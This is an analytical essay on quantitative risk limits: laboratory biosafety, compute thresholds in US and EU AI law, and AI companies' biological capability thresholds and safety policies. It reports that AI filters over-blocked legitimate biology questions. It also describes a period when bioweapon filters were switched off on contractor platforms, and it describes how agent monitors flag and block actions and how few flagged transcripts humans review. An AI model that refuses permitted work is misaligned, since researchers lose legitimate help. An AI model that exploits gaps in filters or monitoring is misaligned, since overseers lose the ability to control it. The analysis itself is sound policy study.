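Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish incidents by biosafety level, and wanted individual laboratories to report losses, releases and thefts openly. Mandatory reporting of infections would help most if laboratories also had to report the hours their staff worked with each type of pathogen, because calculating an infection rate requires those hours. *Lab Acquired Infections*, by Wain-Hobson, discusses a 2024 review by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues that gathered reports of laboratory infections and escapes worldwide from 2000 to 2021. The review is a better record of what has gone wrong than was available for the 2014 and 2015 estimates, but it cannot replace a count of the work done safely.

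If 300 BSL3 laboratories reported for ten years, an infection rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year would produce about six infections, and reports of no infections would be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. These records could not confirm Fouchier's rate of one in a million, because that would take about 3 million laboratory-years without an infection. Evidence for a rate that low has to come from the individual safeguards.

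Researchers could measure several of these fairly cheaply. They could observe how often workers wear masks incorrectly or fail to kill a sample before moving it, as Casagrande recommended for human error generally. Regular blood tests would reveal infections that nobody noticed, and would not depend on a laboratory's willingness to report them. Klotz suspected that some flu laboratories preferred not to report infections of uncertain origin because the follow-up takes so much time. Unannounced drills could show how quickly an exposed worker reaches quarantine.

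Some inputs would stay uncertain, because nobody can ethically test whether a ferret-adapted virus spreads between people or how many it would kill. All six ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air survived, but this is weak evidence about how deadly it is. With so few animals, the true death rate in ferrets could be as high as 46 percent.

Better data would also not be enough unless both sides agreed beforehand how to use it. A limit on pandemic probability would need instructions as exact as those for the 1976 survival test for weakened bacteria. They would have to specify which accident records to use, what accident rate to assume when there have been no accidents, and how much to assume an untested safeguard reduces the risk.

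Suppose, for example, that the instructions were to use the 95 percent upper limit for infections, give credit for vaccination, allow at most a tenfold reduction for drugs and quarantine together, and ignore untested safeguards. Fouchier's laboratory would then have a pandemic risk of roughly 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 30,000 a year. That is about a million times his own estimate and a fortieth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Ten such laboratories would exceed the threshold in the example, slightly at the low end of this range and by a wide margin at the high end. Fouchier could fairly call these instructions too cautious, but he would know which safeguards to test to get a lower estimate.

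## Frontier AI limits based on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it as a proxy for a model's danger, much as officials in the 1990s used key length for encryption. A company that exceeds a set threshold usually has to file a report or carry out an assessment, but it can continue the work.

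### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but can test the model for dangerous abilities only once it exists. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

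Outsiders can make a rough check of training compute from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, the usual chip for such work in 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 20,000 of them nearly five months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, which makes it hard to hide.

Compute also used to track capability fairly well, since each generation of leading models was better than the last and trained with far more compute. The burden would fall on few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a handful can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

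### The numbers in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. It set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a small specialised model could be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The timing reflected the change of administration, as it did with the gain-of-function policy that spring.

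The EU's AI Act set a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 used 10²⁶ again. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

| Rule | Test | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Reports to the Commerce Department on training plans, security and safety tests |
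| EU AI Act, applied to these models since August 2025 | 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, then testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | A public report on each new model; for the larger companies, a published safety framework |
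| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Modelled on California's | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes the three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the rules in the table bars a company from training or releasing a model just because it exceeds the compute threshold, though the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk.

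In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the capabilities that worry regulators. The company can argue that it lacks them, but carries the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results or the number of business users. California's law has neither kind of flexibility, which makes it more predictable but makes the choice of threshold more important.

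A California Assembly committee added the revenue test to an earlier draft, at $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford compliance staff, but it has little to do with how dangerous their models are. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations and owe only the lighter duties.

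In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a crude threshold does less harm.

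### An export rule for model weights

The nearest AI counterpart to the encryption export controls lasted four months. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Weights are the values of a model's parameters after training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close partners.

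The rule exempted published weights, and also closed models weaker than the best published one. A company might therefore need a licence for a model it kept secret but not for an equally powerful one it posted online. This seemingly perverse result follows from the simple decision rule, because refusing a licence removes hardly any of the risk if anyone can download an equally good model. US officials had made a similar concession for freely available encryption code in January 2000.

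Model weights were probably a better target for export controls than ciphers. Good mathematicians anywhere could write a strong cipher from published papers, whereas a copy of the weights saves a rival the whole cost of training. The main weakness of the controls was that a licence requirement doesn't prevent theft, which is how a hostile government would most likely get the weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Since that status mainly limited how many chips they could buy, we can infer very little from the withdrawal about whether controls on model weights were worthwhile.

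### How well the number tracks capability

The 10²⁶ threshold appears to miss some frontier models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training.

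SB 53 requires a public report on each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On a plain reading, most of the year's Claude models did not require one, however capable they were, though Anthropic publishes such reports voluntarily. The disclosure covers only one company, and a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that it says "most", so the largest Claude models could have exceeded the threshold.

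Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so reaching a given level of capability takes less compute than before. Most tests of AI models become too easy within months or years, so no single test can track this over a long period. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) statistically combined many tests to put model capability and test difficulty on the same scale. They then compared how much compute it took to reach a given capability at different dates, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Earlier estimates were lower, such as the threefold a year used in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

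If these rates continue, the compute needed for the performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today will fall as follows.

| Years from now | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, it will take about 15 months before a model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold can match one that just reaches California's higher threshold today. At the slower rate, it will take a little over two years. A sixfold yearly gain is almost four times as fast as the growth in computer speed that made key-length limits outdated.

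The training run also becomes easier to hide. A thousand H100 chips could perform 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in under three months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the computing that chips provide per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year, and concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware to detect training runs that produce the same capability. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost of the $140 million run to about $2.3 million after two years.

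There are good reasons not to extend the table very far. Some training methods may save compute only in large runs, so the rate may not hold for much smaller ones. Developers also improve small models by training them on the output of larger ones, but someone must first train the larger model, and a threshold might apply to that model. Kaplan's disclosure, however, does not depend on extending the table.

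As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of any given size, so a fixed compute threshold gradually covers more developers who are well behind the leaders. Lawmakers may have to raise the threshold if they want to cover only the few most advanced developers, but they have to lower it if they want to keep covering models of a given capability.

### Compute as a first filter

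Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and a less direct one than a model's capabilities. On this view, officials should use compute as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination and perhaps some basic precautions. They should not use it directly for high-stakes decisions, such as whether a company may release a model.

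*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a similar case in response to Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who had questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that the thresholds could quickly become obsolete. It grants that Hooker raised relevant problems but argues that her criticism neglects what regulators should use the thresholds for.

The decision rule supports a low threshold for a light requirement such as testing. Suppose that testing a model costs $1 million and, on its own, removes only 1 percent of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance that the model causes such a loss is above 1 in 100,000. A ban that cost $10 billion and removed half the risk would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 1 in 500. Training compute can therefore be a good enough basis for deciding which models must be tested, even if officials can infer almost nothing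 from it about the probability of disaster.

Using a compute threshold as a first filter for testing is a good answer to the objection that large models may be harmless, since the developer of a harmless one loses only the cost of the tests. It is much weaker against Newsom's objection that small models may be dangerous, because a model below the threshold may never be tested. A first filter can have many false positives but should have few false negatives. By that standard, 10²⁶ operations was already too high a threshold for individual models in 2026. It may still work for identifying companies, since a leading developer is likely to exceed it with at least one model.

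Some of the false negatives could be deliberate. A developer could start from someone else's published model and do only the additional training, or run a modest model for much longer on each answer, which uses no training compute. California counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total, which helps with the first method if regulators also count the original developer's training. No threshold on training compute can address the second method.

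### Proposals to change or replace the number

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. It also reports Sacks's argument that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

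Kaplan's disclosure weakens the first part of this argument, at least for Anthropic, because a model can evidently advance the frontier with less than ten times the proposed threshold. The worry about small companies is more convincing. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million on H100 chips, and the cost falls each year, so plenty of startups will be able to afford one. Anthropic could also gain from rules that cost its smaller rivals proportionally more. A revenue test would spare most of those rivals, but it would miss the occasional rich laboratory with no sales.

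Any compute threshold that lawmakers choose now will need changing soon, so they should also decide who can change it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold without a new law. California lawmakers removed a provision from their frontier AI law that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covers. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. NIH's recombinant DNA rules went unchanged for a long time, which suggests that the EU's arrangement is better.

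California may also make the duties stricter. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended state standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing throughout training and use. Covering all companies would avoid the false negatives of a compute threshold, but the state would still need a way to decide which models testers should examine most closely.

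In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose measuring compute across a whole company instead of for each model. Companies would log all their computing by purpose and disclose how much goes to making AI more capable. A company could not avoid scrutiny by training models more efficiently, because its other experiments would still count. But somebody would have to decide which work counts as making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, though they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

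Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Unlike compute, it automatically accounts for more efficient training methods. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

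The omission is serious. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from somewhat different test settings, but a regulator using loss alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks, and would prefer limits based largely on what finished models can do.

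## Frontier AI limits based on dangerous capabilities

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so AI companies have also set limits based on dangerous abilities. These limits are usually if-then commitments, which require a company to have specific, stricter safeguards in place if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one.

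People can agree on an if-then commitment while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help anyone build a weapon gives up little by promising safeguards in case it does. A company also commits before it has a finished model that it badly wants to sell.

### Three biological thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) each include a threshold for help with biological weapons. Their wording is below.

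| Company | The "if" | The "then" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on dangerous questions and answers, vetting of exempt users, security against theft |
| OpenAI | A model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
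| Google DeepMind | A model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A review of the safeguards before release, and stronger security |

Each of these thresholds depends on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" rather than a number. These words are as open to disagreement as "substantial risk" in the 2026 US policy on gain-of-function research.

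The thresholds concern uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available tools, so the measured uplift depends on which tools are used for comparison. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 stays fixed as AI improves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, instead describes a comparison with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in a small trial of whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam. The result was not statistically significant.

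Comparing a new model with a rival's is the right way to estimate how much one release adds to the risk. But if every developer does this, each can truthfully report that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, while the total danger keeps growing. Comparing each new model with the same fixed baseline avoids this problem.

### From a threat model to a decision

A company first needs a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. Anthropic's threshold is based on an individual or small group with roughly an undergraduate science education trying to make a known biological agent that could start a pandemic. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assumed that such a project would take months and that non-experts would need dozens of answers from the model. The threshold then specifies how much help is too much, tests estimate how much the model gives, and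 executives decide which safeguards to apply.

A mistake at any step carries through to the decision. Anthropic's filters, for example, work best against someone who must get past them repeatedly. The company acknowledges that it would be less confident in them if one session were enough to produce a usable plan.

Testing is probably the hardest step, because testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. They use proxies instead, and many of these can only rule danger out. Such proxies measure something a useful assistant would need, such as knowledge of virology, so a model that scores badly is probably too weak to help. A good score proves much less, because a model can know virology without being able to help someone make a virus. To show that a model is dangerous, testers need evidence that people get further with it than without it, which means recruiting volunteers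 and waiting for them to finish.

Models now pass most of the tests that are easy to run. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, human experts scored 22.1 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026, scored 48.3 percent. Anthropic nevertheless kept 3.7 Sonnet under its lighter safeguards, evidently because it did not regard outscoring experts on a test as proof of danger. That was reasonable, but a test that every model passes also cannot show that a model is safe.

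### May 2025: stricter safeguards without proof

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels used in virology laboratories. The filters, vetting and security in the table make up ASL-3. In May 2025 the company had to decide whether two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, needed ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Claude, while the others had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte, a consulting firm, gave the control group an average of 25 percent, users of Sonnet 4 42 percent, and users of Opus 4 63 percent, though all the participants who used Opus 4 made critical errors. The Opus 4 average was 2.53 times the control group's. Anthropic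 had set 2.8 times as the level that would call for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so on this measure alone Opus 4 did not need them.

But the score for Opus 4 had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could plausibly have been between 2.0 and 3.0. The top of Sonnet 4's range was about 2.1. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 22 percent instead of 25, the same plans would have put Opus 4 above the 2.8 threshold. If it had scored 40 percent, no model could have reached the threshold, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

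Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, though its errors would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but was no longer comfortable doing so for Opus 4. It applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without showing that the model had crossed the threshold.

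Anthropic made this decision because of where its policy placed the burden of proof. In October 2024 it had replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement for a positive argument that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anyone who wanted lighter safeguards had to make that argument, and nobody could do so for Opus 4. The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA worked in much the same way, since researchers could earn a lower containment level with evidence. Anthropic later applied ASL-3 to any model about as capable as Opus 4 and reserved its expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards.

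The precaution was sensible. If the safeguards cost as much and removed as much of the risk as the restriction on ten flu laboratories in the earlier example, they would be worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 50,000 a year. Evidence can support a probability that high even when it is far too weak to prove that a model has crossed a threshold.

The filters also block some legitimate questions from biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85 percent to reduce false positives. The company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work, and that the company could correct this without giving up the safeguard.

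### Novices in the laboratory

A good plan is of little use to someone who lacks laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive, and experts disagree about how much of a barrier this is. The first studies found that AI gave little help even with planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. An exercise by RAND, a US think tank, also found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

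Later studies used better models, and some took place in real laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could consult OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. Staff helped anyone who got stuck.

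*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone. The rest could also use leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance, and had to work out which materials they needed. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

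*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer.

| Study | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Marks for a written plan | 63% | 25% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | Over 17% | About 5% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Completed the procedure within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
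| Hong and colleagues | Completed the three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 |

AI helped novices far more with written and computer tasks than with laboratory work, though the gap is a little smaller than some summaries suggest. AI made novices about 3.5 times as accurate on the computer tasks. The review describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, so it may help largely by finding the right information.

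The laboratory results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. So few people finished the core tasks in the large trial that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Participants with AI got further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

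The Los Alamos pilot was too small to be conclusive. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, but the difference had nearly disappeared after a second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal a difference between the groups, partly because staff helped the participants.

These trials also tested models that are now well out of date. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every AI agent they tested beat the median human expert on three computer-based biology tasks. One agent wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. If robots can do more of the bench work, a novice's lack of laboratory skill will be less of a barrier, although the novice would still need access to the robots.

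In April 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, reports that scores in a virology planning trial averaged 68 percent with the model and 27 percent without AI, again a ratio of about 2.5. But plans made with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6. *CB Threat Models*, a companion summary, reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it.

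There is also some evidence that people try to misuse these models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes biological misuse among the activity the company had disrupted since December 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this included research that could have led to biological weapons. Such cases are directly relevant to the probability of harm, but it is hard to know how far the people involved would have got.

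### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper. In explaining the change, it wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials had not settled the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time the results arrived.

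Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed it "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep ASL-3 or stronger protections against its models helping with known weapons. Many of the stronger measures, such as security against the best-resourced thieves, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

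Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. One is having a clear lead over its competitors. The other is having strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can contain catastrophic risks, in which case it would have to match them. (In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.)

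The company gave three main reasons. Ambiguous evidence had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the higher standards. RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

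A collective action problem underlies these. If one developer pauses and the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the cautious developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. In the simple decision rule, e, the share of the risk that a lone pause removes, may therefore be close to zero.

The argument is sound on its own terms, but every leading company could make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also profits from the conclusion, so it deserves closer scrutiny. Ambiguous evidence is a poor reason to drop a commitment. In May 2025 the company applied the safeguards despite ambiguous evidence, and the burden was bearable. The difference later was that the next set of safeguards was expected to be more burdensome.

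### A reworded threshold

Anthropic has a second biological threshold, for help in creating new weapons. Until May 2026, it covered AI that could "significantly help" the people who might attempt this. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. To meet the new standard, a model must enable a well-funded team with recent PhDs to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

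In June, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 and judged it below the threshold for new weapons, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such a model seems unlikely to have stayed below the old threshold.

Anthropic said the new wording better describes the threat it is worried about. The wording is more precise, since it specifies the team, the task and the comparison. The change also had little practical effect, because crossing the threshold would mainly have committed the company to extending ASL-3 protections to more uses and advising policymakers. Still, a threshold does not constrain a developer much if the developer can redefine it just as its models approach it.

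NIH had a better procedure for changing its recombinant DNA rules than Anthropic has for changing its AI limits. From 1978, NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before an open meeting. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, but the public may first see a new version on the day it takes effect. Testing each new model against both the old and new wording for a year would show outsiders what the change had done.

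Testers also cannot easily be sure that a model is below a threshold if they have not seen its best work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that on one test Anthropic gave human specialists 2 to 10 times the resources it gave the model. The model could use up to a million tokens, worth about $50, while a specialist's time costs $150 to $250 an hour. More computing might have raised the model's score.

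### Eleven months with the filters off

An if-then commitment also fails if the safeguard is not working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a serious case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025, when the company introduced ASL-3, until April 2026, its biological filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

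Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but it now considers it more likely that other gaps exist. It raised its February assessment of the risk posed by its models from "very low" to "low".

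So for most of a year Anthropic wrongly believed that it was meeting its commitment. Its tests of the filters could not have revealed this, because the problem was not in the filters. An inspector would have had to check every route to the model to find it.

The disclosure is also the best evidence in favour of the Risk Reports, which Anthropic introduced in February partly to make up for its weaker commitments. The commentator thezvi had been sceptical of the reports but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to reveal.

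### How much the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

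Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Without that definition, nobody can check whether a threshold is set at the right level. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 times, for example, was precise but did not correspond to any stated probability of an attack. The 1976 survival limit for weakened bacteria was also precise but did not correspond to any stated probability of harm.

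The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation regulators can estimate accident rates from millions of flights, and AI companies have no comparable data. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether the documents contained a commitment, which may differ from what a company does. Their criticism of the wording is stronger. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", so outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken a commitment. Vague wording also makes a framework difficult to violate, which matters in California, where a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

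### Reactions to the dropped pause

Williams and Freund assessed the new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, which might have prompted governments to act. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic and complained that it had made the old commitment seem more binding than it was. Anthropic had failed to correct that impression, so people may now be less confident that it will keep its new promises.

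Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. The old commitment had never been absolute. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very burdensome measures. They concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that nobody will follow.

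This argument about honesty is persuasive, but Anthropic could have promised more and still been honest. It could have committed to a pause of fixed length, or to one that ended if a rival released an equally capable model. Either would have limited how far it could fall behind. Williams and Freund themselves suggest promises that would be easier to keep, such as minimum spending on safety goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

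On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had said in April that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit. But a voluntary pause is not a substitute for an if-then commitment, because competitors and governments cannot know in advance what evidence would lead the company to stop.

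## Automated AI research and the 2026 proposals to slow it

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of the next models. If a better model speeds up this work, its successor arrives sooner and speeds the work up further. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that no system could yet do this but warned that recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

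Much of the worry is that testing may not keep up with development. The laboratory trials with novices, for example, tested models that were out of date by the time the results arrived. If companies start building each model before anyone has finished testing the last one, they will be relying on models that nobody has properly examined.

Supervision of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) is already stretched. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. A monitoring system had blocked about 1 in 47,000 of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but people review only roughly the 50 most urgent, so they rely on software to choose the right ones.

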